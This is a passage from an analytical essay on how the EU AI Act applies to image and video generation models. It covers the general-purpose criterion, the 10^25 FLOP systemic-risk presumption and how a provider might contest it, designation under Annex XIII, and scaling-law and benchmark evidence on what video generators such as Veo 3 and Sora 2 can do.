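| Generating music from prompts that include lyrics | Yes, because sung lyrics count as speech |
| Generating sound effects | Yes, because it generates speech, though of low quality |
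| Playing chess or video games | No |
| Modelling weather patterns or physical systems | No |

The music model is hard to reconcile with the first premise. It can produce a film score, a lullaby, an advertising jingle or a dance track from a written prompt, which is arguably as much variety as an image generator offers, and Recital 99 names audio alongside images. Yet the Commission describes generating music as a narrow set of tasks. Similarly, it treats the speech model's ability to read any text aloud as a single narrow ability, even though the model could be used in audiobooks, satellite navigation and telephone menus. So neither varied output nor use in a variety of products is enough to make a model general-purpose.

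The guidelines explain the inclusion of visual models by the range of their outputs, and the same reasoning would seem to cover the music model. They don't draw the reasonable distinction that pictures can perhaps carry more information about the world than music can. A picture can be a diagram, a map, a product design or a set of assembly instructions, and music can't easily be any of these.

The two image examples, upscaling and filling in missing parts (inpainting), help the defender. If each is a narrow task, the Commission must regard them as distinct from each other and from drawing a new picture. By that count, a single model that can do all three, and can also colour old photographs, change the lighting and replace a background, performs a fair number of distinct tasks. The first premise is unconvincing as the Commission wrote it, because the range of subjects a model can draw is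 weak evidence of the range of tasks it can perform. But its conclusion is probably true of a generator that performs many different operations on pictures. The case would be stronger if experiments showed that large video models can also do things beyond visual work, such as solving puzzles.

The second premise depends on what "significant generality" means, since Article 3(63) requires it as well as a wide range of tasks. If the two phrases mean the same thing, the premise is true by definition, but one phrase is redundant, and lawyers try to avoid reading statutes that way. If generality means competence across different kinds of ability, a model could perform fifty visual tasks and still lack it. In its examples, the Commission treats the two conditions as one and asks only whether the set of tasks is narrow. The word "significant" suggests that a model can be general enough without being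 able to do everything, and recital 99 suggests that lawmakers thought image and video models could meet that standard. A court would probably accept the Commission's reading for a broad text-to-video model, though the guidelines offer a weaker argument for it than they do for language models.

### Four hard cases

Text-to-image and text-to-video models are easy to classify because the criterion names them. Four other kinds of visual model are harder. Suppose each took 10^24 FLOP to train, so that the only question is whether its abilities qualify.

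The guidelines are inconsistent about whether a visual model must work from text. The criterion requires a model to generate images or video from text, but in the examples the European Commission says that an upscaler, which starts from a picture, meets the criterion because it "can generate images". This wording may be left over from the April draft, in which any image output was enough. If it was deliberate, a visual model doesn't need a text prompt to meet the criterion.

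**A talking-avatar model** animates a portrait so that the person seems to speak. If the user supplies a script, the model generates both speech and video from text, so it meets the criterion on any reading. If the user supplies a recording, the model meets the criterion only on the loose reading. In both cases, the Commission would probably regard the task as narrow, because it resembles generating speech from text with a moving face added.

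That conclusion is less certain if the company made the avatar model by fine-tuning its own general video generator. Such fine-tuning is part of the original model's lifecycle, but the European Commission doesn't explain whether to judge generality by the original model or by the specialised version that customers receive. The rule is clearer for a company that fine-tunes someone else's generator. According to the Commission, that company becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For a generator trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, that means more than 10^24 FLOP of fine-tuning.

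A model trained from scratch only to generate avatars would remain outside the presumption even at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, because the Act's systemic-risk rules apply only to general-purpose models. It might still impersonate a real person better than any general video generator. If deepfakes are the reason for regulating video models, the presumption clearly leaves out a model it should cover.

**A general image editor**, which changes a picture according to a written instruction such as "remove the car and make it evening", should count as general-purpose. The case for calling it general is stronger than for a model that only draws new pictures, because it performs many of the operations that the Commission treats as separate tasks. A company could claim that the editor fails the criterion because it doesn't make images from text alone. That claim is weak, since the instruction is text, the output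 is an image, and a user could probably start from a blank picture.

**An image-to-video model with no text input** continues a still photograph as a short clip. It doesn't count as a general-purpose model on the strict reading of the criterion, but on the loose reading it does unless it is narrow. It probably is narrow, because users can choose the starting picture but can't specify what happens in the clip, and the model performs a single operation, as an upscaler does.

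A developer could try to avoid the criterion by removing the text box from a broad text-to-video generator. The Commission can respond by applying the exception for models that fail the criterion but still display significant generality, or by treating the reduced version as part of the original model's lifecycle. Removing the text box also may not remove text input entirely, since users can still instruct the model if it follows words or arrows drawn on the starting image.

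An action-conditioned world model predicts the next frames of a scene from actions, such as key presses or commands to a robot. The closest examples in the guidelines are models that play video games and models of physical systems, but neither fits well. A world model generates the game rather than playing it, and it generates images of a physical system rather than the forecasts a weather model would produce. A world model trained on one game or for one warehouse robot is narrow. One that builds new scenes from a written description and lets a user explore them meets the criterion because it generates video from text.

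It is unclear whether a world model counts as general-purpose if it covers streets, homes, factories and forests but accepts only actions and a starting image. The criterion indicates that it does not, so the Commission would have to invoke the exception to classify it as general-purpose. Developers could use the model to train robots, test driving software and make games, but in each case it only predicts what the camera will record next. The Commission's case would be stronger if the model could also control a robot. NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 does not raise this question because it also generates language.

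### Scoring generality directly

The criterion relies on compute and type of output because the Commission considered it infeasible to list the required capabilities. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring capabilities instead. It is another external study for the Joint Research Centre and does not represent the Commission's position.

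They start from a list of 14 abilities in an earlier study, which drew on a psychological theory of human intelligence, and select four:

- attention and search, or finding relevant items in a stream of information;
- comprehension and compositional expression, or extracting meaning and expressing ideas;
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction, or generalising from examples and instructions;
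- quantitative and logical reasoning.

Visual processing and navigation are on the longer list, but Burden and colleagues leave them out of the core set, though they accept that a different selection could be defensible. An image generator would therefore get no direct credit for its strongest ability.

A language model follows written rules to rate how much of each ability a test question demands. The recommended collection, ADeLe (Annotated Demand Levels), has more than 16,000 questions rated this way. To score a model's reasoning, an evaluator groups the questions by the level of reasoning they need. At each level, the evaluator discards questions that demand a higher level of some other ability, so that a failure of comprehension, for instance, isn't counted as a failure of reasoning. The model's score is the level at which it answers half the questions correctly. Burden and colleagues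 would also calibrate the levels against people, so that about one person in a thousand could solve a question at level 3.

In principle, this method could score a purely visual model. The model must first be able to receive instructions for flexible tasks, which a text-to-image generator can do but an upscaler cannot. The instructions need not be text, so a model that learns a task from example pictures could also meet this requirement. Evaluators must then match the tests to the model's inputs and outputs. For example, they might ask an image model to circle every red book on a crowded shelf, complete a sequence of shapes, or draw a clock as it will look in 40 minutes.

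Someone would have to write those tests. Burden and colleagues illustrate their method only with language models, including versions of GPT-4 and Llama 3, and their list of common modalities includes images but not video. Marking pictures is also harder than marking written answers. Evaluators would also have to decide whether to test the generator alone or with other components. If a language model works out the time and gives the generator the positions of the clock's hands, the result measures the language model. Burden and colleagues ask evaluators to specify such extra components in advance, but leave policymakers to decide which to allow.

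The rule for combining the four scores would matter more for visual models than for the language models in the study. Burden and colleagues consider averaging the scores in three ways or counting how many exceed a threshold. The choice of average made little difference for the models they tested because those models' abilities were fairly balanced. Suppose a video model scores 4 for search and for comprehension but only 1 for abstraction and for reasoning. Its arithmetic mean is 2.5, its geometric mean 2 and its harmonic mean 1.6, so it fails a threshold of 3 on every average. The same model passes if the rule requires a score of at least 3 in any two of the four areas.

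The study and the guidelines could therefore classify the same model differently. A generator that draws almost anything well but reasons poorly meets the Commission's criterion but would fail most versions of the test that Burden and colleagues propose. The Commission says it may take benchmarks into account in the future. In its April 2025 draft, it considered them "still too immature" to be reliable criteria for classifying models.

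## What "most advanced" means for a model that makes pictures

A general-purpose video generator falls under the systemic-risk rules if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission designates it as equivalent. Three provisions connect training compute with systemic risk:

1. A systemic risk is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models (Article 3(65)).
2. High-impact capabilities are those at least equal to what "the most advanced general-purpose AI models" have shown (Article 3(64)).
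3. The law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has such capabilities (Article 51(2)).

The Act uses compute as a proxy for a model's capabilities. According to the European Commission's page on Article 51, the underlying test is whether a model has high-impact capabilities, as evaluated with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". The Commission is supposed to specify those tools in delegated acts, which are detailed rules it adopts under the Act. The article itself still contains no measurable criterion other than compute.

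The definition is also relative, so the standard rises as the leading models improve. The European Commission confirms in its guidelines that it has no fixed level of capability in mind. A video model could be among the most advanced when its provider notifies the Commission and be well behind two years later. The Commission's *Article 52* page sets out no procedure for that case. A provider presents its arguments with the notification and may ask for a reassessment later only if the Commission has designated its model under Annex XIII.

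### Two possible comparisons

Suppose the company's 2 × 10^25 FLOP model is the best video generator in the world. It can turn a paragraph into a minute of coherent film, but it can't write a program, plan a journey or answer a question about tax law. It falls far short of the leading language models if it is compared with all general-purpose models, but if it is compared only with other video generators, it is by definition the most advanced, however modest its abilities are.

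The main articles support comparing an image or video model with all general-purpose models. Article 3(64) treats these models as a single class and doesn't mention modality, and Article 51(2) sets one threshold for all of them. The European Commission's *Recital 111* page adds that systemic risks result from "particularly high capabilities" and that thresholds should predict a model's generality. Comparing video generators only with each other would reveal little about how general any of them is.

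The best evidence for comparing models within each modality is in Annex XIII, which lists the criteria for designating models. In the adopted text published by the Council of the EU, point (d) requires the Commission to consider a model's input and output modalities and "the state of the art thresholds for determining high-impact capabilities for each modality". The words "for each modality" would be pointless if one threshold applied to the whole field. The same point lists text-to-image models as an example and biological sequences as a specific type of input or output. A model that designs proteins is unlikely to match a leading language model at most tasks, so lawmakers apparently thought strength in one area could matter.

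These texts could be reconciled. Annex XIII applies when the Commission decides whether a model has capabilities or an impact *equivalent* to high-impact capabilities. Perhaps the presumption compares a model with the whole field, whereas designation lets the Commission ask whether a model is as far ahead in video as the leading language models are in language. However, "high-impact capabilities" is a defined term that should mean the same in the annex as in Article 3, and the annex refers to determining those capabilities for each modality.

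Each comparison leads to odd results if taken strictly. If a model had to match the leaders in every respect, a language model that writes excellent code but can't generate images would fall short of a natively multimodal model that does both. Nobody seems to want that result. If matching the leaders in a single ability were enough, the video generator would qualify after all, because it makes better video than any multimodal model. A comparison with the whole field therefore needs a way to weigh abilities against each other, and the Commission's remark that no other modality confers such a wide range of capabilities is a reason to give language the most weight.

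Comparing models only within their own modality would classify far more of them as having systemic risk than the Commission seems to intend. Under Article 51(1)(a), high-impact capabilities are enough for this classification, whatever the training compute. The world's best image generator would therefore qualify even if its developer had used only 10^24 FLOP to train it, and so would the best model in any other modality, if that model counts as general-purpose. The Commission has given no sign of treating such models this way.

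On balance, comparing a model with the whole field fits Articles 3 and 51 better, and modality matters mainly for designation. The guidelines don't settle the question. They quote Article 3(64) without the words "general-purpose AI", leaving only "the most advanced models". Read literally, this would allow comparison with specialised models too, but the Act's wording takes priority.

### How a company contests the presumption

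The process begins when a company estimates its compute before the main training run. If the estimate is below the threshold, the company must keep monitoring its compute throughout the model's lifecycle, because later fine-tuning could take the total past 10^25. If the estimate is above the threshold, the company must submit a notification within two weeks that explains how it arrived at the figure. It may also include arguments against the classification.

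Article 52 requires these arguments to be "sufficiently substantiated" and to show that, because of its specific characteristics, the model exceptionally does not present systemic risks. The European Commission describes two ways to do this. The company can argue that its model lacks high-impact capabilities and so can't present systemic risks, which are specific to those capabilities. Or it can concede that the model has these capabilities but argue that the model still presents no systemic risk.

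A company that concedes that its model has the most advanced capabilities can't escape classification by citing existing or planned safeguards. The Commission rejects this argument because it considers that the model still poses the risks and that the provider must keep assessing and reducing them. A filter that blocks images of politicians, for instance, would help the company comply with its duties but would not exempt it from them.

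The company has to produce the evidence. When a company disputes its model's capabilities, the Commission checks whether it has presented arguments "manifestly calling into question" the presumption. The company apparently needs only to cast doubt on the presumption, not disprove it, but the doubt has to be obvious. The article itself uses the word "demonstrate", which sounds more demanding, and a court might hold companies to that.

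The Commission expects benchmark results as evidence, either achieved or forecast. A forecast might come from a scaling analysis, in which a developer trains several smaller models and extrapolates from the results. The Commission also strongly advises companies to describe the model's architecture, size, training data, input and output modalities, expected use of tools and anything else that bears on its capabilities. It then considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold and how well compute indicates that the model is among the most advanced.

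Because the notification may come before training, a video company might have only forecasts to offer as evidence. It would have to show that its model won't acquire certain abilities, which is difficult because developers sometimes discover abilities they didn't plan. Recital 111 says that the full range of a model's capabilities may become clearer only after its release.

Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's decision, and the company's duties apply in the meantime. Before rejecting the company's arguments, the Commission must send it a draft decision, hear its response and give it access to the file. A rejection confirms that the duties have applied since the model met the condition for classification. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end only when it informs the company. A company with a good case could therefore spend months testing for systemic risks, reporting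 incidents and securing its model before its duties end.

Acceptance is also conditional. The company has to notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision are about to change substantially, which would probably include adding a language model to the generator. The Commission can then reverse its decision. It can also do so if it learns that the company's information was substantially incomplete or wrong. It can check some of that information itself, since its enforcement powers now include obtaining access to models for evaluation, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

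### The case for a 2 × 10^25 FLOP video model

The company would probably start by pointing out that its model doesn't converse, write code, carry out plans or use tools, and it would quote the Commission's guidelines on the narrower range of image and video models. This argument is very strong if the comparison is with the whole field. The Commission could answer by citing the words "for each modality" in Annex XIII. It could also ask for evidence that the model is narrow, for instance that it can't solve visual puzzles or predict how objects will behave, rather than infer this from the type of output alone.

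The Commission could also point to the word "exceptionally" in Article 52. The article allows for a particular model with unusual characteristics, but the argument from narrowness applies to nearly every standalone video generator. If the Commission accepted that argument once, it would have little reason to refuse the next company, so it might prefer to deal with the whole class by changing the threshold through a delegated act. The company could fairly reply that "specific characteristics" need not be unique, and that a video generator is exceptional among models above 10^25 FLOP, most of which are probably language models.

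Next, the company could argue that 2 × 10^25 FLOP no longer puts a model at the frontier. Meta used almost twice as much for Llama 3.1 405B, which it released in 2024. The company could also cite the guidelines, which say that the Commission considers how far a model exceeds the threshold. This one exceeds it by a factor of only two. Among video generators, however, the same total suggests a leading model, since it is at least six times the estimate for the main training stages of Movie Gen, Meta's 2024 video model.

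A scaling analysis could support both arguments. The company might train four smaller versions of its generator and show that extra compute made the clips sharper and more consistent but hardly affected the results on reasoning tasks. The Commission would want to know whether the tasks were suitable and whether the trend would continue at full size, since a much larger model might succeed at a task that all four small ones fail.

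The company's remaining arguments would be about harm. Its lawyers might point to the Act's other rules on deepfakes, including the ban that the European Parliament and Council added in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Regardless of training compute, the ban applies to a provider if the system is intended to make non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material, or if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards.

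The ban alone is a weak defence. It covers child abuse material and realistic intimate depictions of identifiable people, but not fraud or political deception. A second rule against a harm also does not show that the harm is not systemic. The regulation's recitals describe intimate deepfakes as a severe risk to fundamental rights that enables "abuse at scale", which is close to the definition of systemic risk.

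A better argument starts from the same recitals, which justify the ban by the "widespread use" of systems that already generate this material. Article 3(65) requires the harm to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and it probably isn't if such systems are widespread. To answer this, the Commission would have to identify something the 2 × 10^25 FLOP model can do that smaller generators can't, such as produce long, consistent footage of an event that never happened.

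The question is harder if the company removed all footage of identifiable people before training. It could describe this as a characteristic of the model, which never learned to reproduce real faces. The guidelines support the company by listing data curation among the information that may bear on capabilities. But the 2026 regulation lists data cleaning among the safeguards against generating intimate material, and safeguards are mitigations, which the Commission does not accept. The company's position would be more convincing if it could show that the model lacks the ability and that users can't restore it with a little fine-tuning or by supplying a photograph.

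The argument from narrowness has the best chance of these, provided the Commission compares the model with the whole field. The developer of a natively multimodal model with the same compute couldn't make this argument. If the developer spent nine tenths of the compute on text and code, the Commission could test how well the model reasons and programs.

### Tests that a video generator cannot take

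The most detailed proposal for measuring high-impact capabilities relies entirely on text and code. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, suggest six benchmarks and work through an example with four of them:

- MMLU-Pro, which has multiple-choice questions with ten options each;
- GPQA-diamond, which has questions that can take a human expert more than half an hour;
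- MATH-level-5, the hardest level of a collection of mathematics problems;
- HumanEval, a set of programming tasks.

The other two test whether a model can work as a software or machine-learning engineer.

Hobbhahn and colleagues combine the results by principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted sum along which the models in a table differ most. Language models that do well on one of these tests tend to do well on the others, so the researchers interpret the largest component as general capability. Their table of more than 30 models produces the formula below, in which M is the result on MMLU-Pro, G on GPQA-diamond, L on MATH-level-5 and H on HumanEval, each written as a fraction between 0 and 1:

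Score = 2.60 × M + 3.27 × G + 2.30 × L + 1.98 × H − 5.25

The threshold is the score of a reference model that the regulator would choose. For illustration, Hobbhahn and colleagues use OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scores 0.99. A model with results of 70%, 50%, 60% and 90% would score about 1.37, so it would count as having high-impact capabilities by this measure. To save effort, the researchers propose testing in stages. A model that gets less than 65% on MMLU-Pro would need no further testing, and the regulator would not assume that it had high-impact capabilities. Later stages add minimum results of 40% on GPQA-diamond and 45% on MATH-level-5.

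A text-to-video model can't take these tests in the ordinary way, because the proposed procedure requires a model to reason in writing before it answers, and the programming tasks require working code. If a regulator treated the missing results as zeros, the video model would score −5.25 and be eliminated at the first stage, even if its developer had used 10^27 FLOP. The regulator would then have adopted the comparison with the whole field by default.

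Hobbhahn and colleagues give a reason not to treat missing results as evidence of low capability. They warn that their method is only as general as the benchmarks it uses, and that coding tests would be useless for assessing biological capabilities. Similarly, a model's inability to answer physics questions is no guide to how well it can fabricate footage of a riot. The proposal therefore seems to provide no measure of what purely visual models can do, and a company that cited it as proof of low capability would be claiming more than it supports.

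A regulator could apply the same statistics to video benchmarks, with a leading video generator as the reference model. The largest component would then measure general ability at making video, and the best generators would pass, as they would in any comparison among video models. Someone has to make a legal decision about which abilities count before the calculation begins. Combining text and video benchmarks in one table would not avoid that decision. Language models and video models would each have results for only one kind of benchmark, so only multimodal models would provide data on how the two kinds of ability relate.

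Video benchmarks might also fail the researchers' selection criteria. They want public, widely accepted tests that cost no more than about $1,000 to run and that one skilled person can set up and run in three days. Judging video often requires human raters, and paying them could make a benchmark expensive. A benchmark must also leave room for improvement, so the researchers drop any on which the three best models score within one percentage point of the maximum.

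The study also has limits for language models. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and using it as the reference today would include many models far from the frontier. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommended updating the tests and thresholds every six months, and they already suspected in 2025 that MMLU-Pro and HumanEval were becoming too easy. They leave open whether their method is suitable for classifying models under the Act, and their study does not represent the Commission's position.

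The tests can be run on natively multimodal models, but the results might have little to do with the pictures those models make. NVIDIA's Cosmos3-Super, for example, has probably passed 10^25 FLOP, counting inherited training. Its language half comes from Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B, so its score would mostly measure Alibaba's training of that model.

### Designation below the threshold

The Commission can also give a model the same status when its compute is below 10^25 FLOP. It can act on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises it. Annex XIII lists what it must take into account:

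- the number of parameters, the training data and the compute;
- the input and output modalities, with the thresholds for each modality;
- benchmark results, including how many tasks the model can do without extra training, how autonomous it is and which tools it can use;
- its reach among businesses and the number of registered end-users.

Reach could matter most for image and video generators. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the internal market once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the Union. That threshold seems easy to reach for a popular generator used by designers, advertisers and online shops. Reaching it does not by itself mean the model has systemic risk, because the Commission must weigh reach along with the other criteria. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and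 colleagues, 2025) examines this criterion separately.

Reach without advanced capabilities may not be enough to classify a model as having systemic risk. Recital 111 treats high-impact capabilities and significant market impact as alternatives, and the European Commission wrote in an earlier version of its Q&A that some models below the state of the art may pose systemic risks through their reach. Article 3(65), however, defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities. If the Commission designated an ordinary image generator because millions of people used it, the provider could argue that its popularity created no risk of the kind the Act defines. The Commission would reply that Article 51(1)(b) expressly covers equivalent impact as well as capabilities, which is the more natural reading of that article.

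A company that the Commission designates under Annex XIII takes on its duties when the Commission informs it of the decision, whereas a company above the threshold has them as soon as its model meets the condition. The designated company has fewer chances to object afterwards. It must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment, and it needs objective, detailed and new reasons. If the Commission keeps the designation, the company must wait another six months to ask again. A separate kind of designation applies to companies that fail to notify the Commission of a model above the threshold. Their duties count from when the model met the condition, and the Commission may fine them.

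More detailed criteria for designation seem unlikely soon. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, February 2026) reported on an internal document in which the Commission had moved these criteria down its priorities for the year. The separate thresholds that Annex XIII mentions for each modality may therefore remain undefined for some time.

Article 52 requires the Commission to ensure that a list of models with systemic risk is published and kept up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets. As of late 2026, no such list appears to be public, nor does any designation or any decision on a company's arguments. A published list might not explain why a video generator was or wasn't included, because the Commission has to give its reasons to the company concerned, but Article 52 does not require it to publish them.

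## What more compute buys in image and video models

The presumption at 10^25 FLOP is based on the assumption that models trained with more compute can do more. Developers of image and video generators can predict fairly accurately how extra compute will reduce a model's errors on its training task, but predicting what the improved model will be able to do is much harder.

### What the scaling laws measure

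A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's errors to its size, its training data or its compute. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, found that similar formulas fit text, images, video and mathematics problems. They used transformers that predict one token at a time rather than diffusion models. The loss, which is the average penalty for wrong predictions, took the same form for every kind of data:

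L(C) = L∞ + (C₀ / C)^α

C is the training compute, and the researchers fitted the other three numbers to their results. L∞ is the irreducible loss, which no amount of compute can remove because the data are partly random. For example, half a photograph of a tree doesn't determine the position of every leaf in the other half. The second term is the reducible loss, which shrinks as compute grows.

For video, the researchers used about 100 hours of web clips at 64 × 64 pixels. Their formula gives a loss of about 1.17 after one petaflop-day of training (8.6 × 10^19 FLOP) and 1.11 after ten. The tenfold increase in compute removes 28% of the reducible loss but only about 5% of the total.

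| Data | Irreducible loss | Exponent α | Fall in reducible loss with ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, 8 × 8 pixels | 3.13 | 0.19 | 35% |
| Images, 32 × 32 pixels | 2.21 | 0.10 | 21% |
| Video, 64 × 64 pixels, compressed | 0.95 | 0.14 | 28% |
| Language | No estimate | 0.048 | 10% of the whole loss |

These percentages don't show that video models gain more from compute than language models do, because a token of compressed video and a token of text contain different kinds of information. A small improvement in one kind of model may matter more than a large improvement in the other.

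Diffusion transformers follow similar laws. *Scalable Diffusion Models* (Peebles, 2023) reported that versions of the original design with more compute per pass reached a lower training loss and made better images. Researchers usually measure image quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how much the statistics of generated images differ from those of real ones, so a lower figure is better. *Scaling Laws for Diffusion Transformers* (Liang, 2026; first released in 2024) fitted a law to training runs of at most 6 × 10^18 FLOP and used it to predict the loss of a text-to-image model with a billion parameters and 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP of training. It also found that FID followed the same trend as the loss. Video diffusion transformers follow a power law too, at least up to about 10^22 FLOP, though they are more sensitive than language models to the learning rate and the batch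 size, which developers choose before training.

Diffusion models have an irreducible loss too. When a picture is almost entirely noise, many different clean pictures could have produced it, so even a perfect network would often be wrong. *Diagnosing and Improving Diffusion Models by Estimating the Optimal Loss Value* (2025) includes this irreducible loss in the scaling law. For one family of image models, the resulting exponent is only 0.014, so ten times the compute would remove about 3% of the reducible loss. Both figures depend on how the researchers weight errors at different noise levels.

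Visible quality also levels off. In *Residual-Stream Burden Shapes Representation Learning in Diffusion Transformers* (2026), FID fell from 6.17 to 3.02 and then to 2.51 across three image models of increasing size, and further training of the largest lowered it only to about 2.06.

None of these experiments comes near the upper threshold. *Abra* (2026), a scaling study of text-to-image models, used ten times as much compute as the only earlier one that its researchers knew of, by Liang's team. Applying the published laws at 10^25 FLOP means extrapolating by a factor of about a thousand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cautions that scaling laws may break down beyond the observed range. It adds that the laws predict technical metrics, so practical performance may not rise smoothly with compute.

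### Why fewer errors on pixels may teach a model less

Language models learned a good deal of arithmetic, programming and chemistry from predicting text, partly because people write down conclusions and procedures. If the next token in a textbook is the calculated load on a beam, a model that can do the calculation will predict it better than one that can't, so a mistake in the reasoning directly raises the loss.

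In video, reasoning accounts for a much smaller share of the loss. In a clip of a chess game filmed from above, a typical move changes two of the 64 squares, about 3% of the board, and a brilliant move changes no more pixels than a blunder. A generator can reduce its error much further by learning how wood reflects light and how hands move than by learning chess strategy. A model can also predict how a chemist's beaker fills without representing what is in it, because many liquids look alike. Henighan and colleagues point out that even in captioned pictures, the caption typically contains far less information than the image.

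Even a small improvement in the loss can matter. Henighan and colleagues fine-tuned image generators of increasing size to classify photographs from ImageNet, a standard labelled collection. The classifiers kept improving with size even when the generators' loss had almost stopped falling. They concluded that the "last few bits" of loss may hold important information about the content of images. *Scaling Properties of Diffusion Models For Perceptual Tasks* (Ravishankar, 2025) likewise reports power laws for estimating depth with image diffusion models, and the laws carried over to tracking motion and outlining partly hidden objects.

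These results are good evidence that visual models learn more about objects and space as they are scaled up. They are much weaker evidence of planning or technical knowledge, since recognising a dog or judging its distance requires neither. In both studies, the researchers adapted the generators to the task, so the results don't show what a user could get from the original models with a prompt.

### What Veo 3 could do from a prompt

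The most optimistic evidence about prompting comes from Google DeepMind, which developed the model it tested, Veo 3. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) gave Veo 3 a starting image and an instruction, such as to move a red circle through a maze to a green one, and checked whether the resulting eight-second clip showed a solution. "Zero-shot" means that nobody had trained or adapted the model for the task.

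Wiedemer and colleagues ran each of 62 tasks twelve times and judged the clips themselves. Veo 3 sharpened a blurred photograph and showed robot hands opening a jar in every attempt. It completed a simple four-by-four sudoku in 67% of attempts, but popped numbered bubbles in the right order in only 8%. When the task was to show a person retrieving a walnut from an aquarium, the person used a tool in 92% of attempts, but the tool avoided passing through the glass in only 8%. The researchers treat any success as a sign that the model has the ability and a success rate near 100% as a sign that it is reliable, so by their standard Veo 3 has many abilities but is reliable at far fewer.

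The study tested seven tasks more systematically, comparing Veo 3 with Veo 2, which Google had announced five months earlier. Most of these tests used sets of 25 to 54 images, with ten attempts per image, and the whole study covered 18,384 clips. On five-by-five mazes, Veo 3 found a solution within ten attempts in 78% of cases, compared with 14% for Veo 2.

The gain is large, but counting success within ten attempts overstates how dependable a model is. If all the mazes were equally hard, a model that succeeded once in every seven attempts would solve about 79% of them within ten. On a test of counting up to nine animals, Veo 3 reached 93% within ten attempts, but random guessing would reach 69%, also within ten attempts. Both models did worse than chance on visual analogies that involved rotating or reflecting a shape. The study may also understate what Veo 3 can do. On one symmetry test,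 scores for the best and worst wordings of the same instruction differed by 64 percentage points, so a better prompt might have improved other results too.

A language model may account for some of the successes, because Google's service uses one to rewrite each prompt before the generator receives it. Wiedemer and colleagues accept that the sudoku solutions probably came from this rewriter. But they found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model that accepts images, could not reliably solve the mazes, the symmetry puzzles or a robot navigation task from the image alone. The rewriter is therefore unlikely to have supplied those solutions, although it may have made the instructions easier for the generator to follow.

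It is less clear that compute explains the gain from Veo 2 to Veo 3, because Google doesn't appear to have published the training compute of either model. Better data, captions or design could also have contributed.

### Tests with less favourable results

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* that the models of that period were "not yet reliable" as reasoners on their own. Their benchmark, MME-CoF, has 59 prompts in 12 categories, including geometry, object counting, charts and medical images. Each model made six clips per prompt, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored them from 0 to 4 on five criteria. OpenAI's Sora 2 had the highest average, 1.72, compared with 1.45 for the preview version of Veo 3 and 0.64 for the first version of Kling.

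The scores for individual criteria are more informative than the averages. No model scored above 0.59 for following instructions, though several scored above 2 for visual stability. Kling scored highest for stability, at 2.43, but only 0.01 for following instructions. Its clips were steady but almost never showed what the prompt described. This would be expected if the model had learned mainly how videos look.

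The benchmark is small, with about five prompts per category, and uses automatic scoring. It also penalises a correct solution if the camera shakes. The scores apply to each service as a whole, so a prompt rewriter could have raised them. If one did, the model alone would score even lower.

*Thinking with Video* (Tong, Mou and colleagues, 2025) compared Sora 2 with three language models that accept images. Its "eyeballing" puzzles require geometric judgement, such as working out which point a reflected ray of light will pass through. Sora 2 could draw the ray, whereas the language models had to answer in text. For written problems, the researchers showed Sora 2 the question as an image and asked it to write a solution on screen and speak the answer.

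| Test (% correct) | Sora 2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyeballing puzzles | 40.2 | 26.5 | 29.7 | 35.1 |
| Mazes | 13.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (inferring a rule from coloured grids) | 1.3 | 1.9 | 0.5 | 5.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 98.9 | 98.9 | 100 | 100 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 36.7 | 88.0 | 94.6 | 87.0 |

Sora 2, a video generator, answered 98.9% of the school mathematics problems correctly, but its written work suggests that the generator itself didn't solve them. Tong and colleagues examined 115 cases in which both the spoken and written answers were right. Only 14% had a fully correct written solution, and in 43% the working was unreadable or illogical.

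The researchers could not turn off any prompt rewriter Sora 2 uses, so they tested Wan 2.5, a video generator whose rewriter users can disable. The final frame of Wan's clips showed the correct answer to 78.4% of a set of school mathematics problems with the rewriter on, and to none with it off. On general-knowledge questions, accuracy fell from 74.1% to zero. The language model that rewrites the prompts had evidently solved the problems and passed the solutions to the generator to draw. Sora 2 probably worked similarly, though the evidence is indirect.

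If a separate model rewrites the prompts, as in the earlier example of Llama writing prompts for an image generator, the generator's own training compute doesn't explain such results.

Sora 2's results on eyeballing puzzles and mazes are harder to attribute to a rewriter, because the exact path of a ray or a route is difficult to describe in words. But Tong and colleagues didn't test Wan on these tasks with the rewriter off. Sora 2's lead on the eyeballing puzzles also depends on the scoring method. It scored 40.2% when its answer was decided by a vote across many frames of each clip, but 33.4%, slightly below Claude, when judged by the last frame alone.

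### Physics from watching videos

Physical prediction should suit video models better than mathematics does, since clips show objects falling, floating and breaking. *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) presents Physics-IQ, a benchmark in which models continue videos of scenes involving fluids, optics, solid objects, magnetism and heat. The researchers conclude that models may be able to learn some physical principles from observation alone, but that "significant challenges remain". A newer version, *Physics-IQ Verified*, appeared in 2026.

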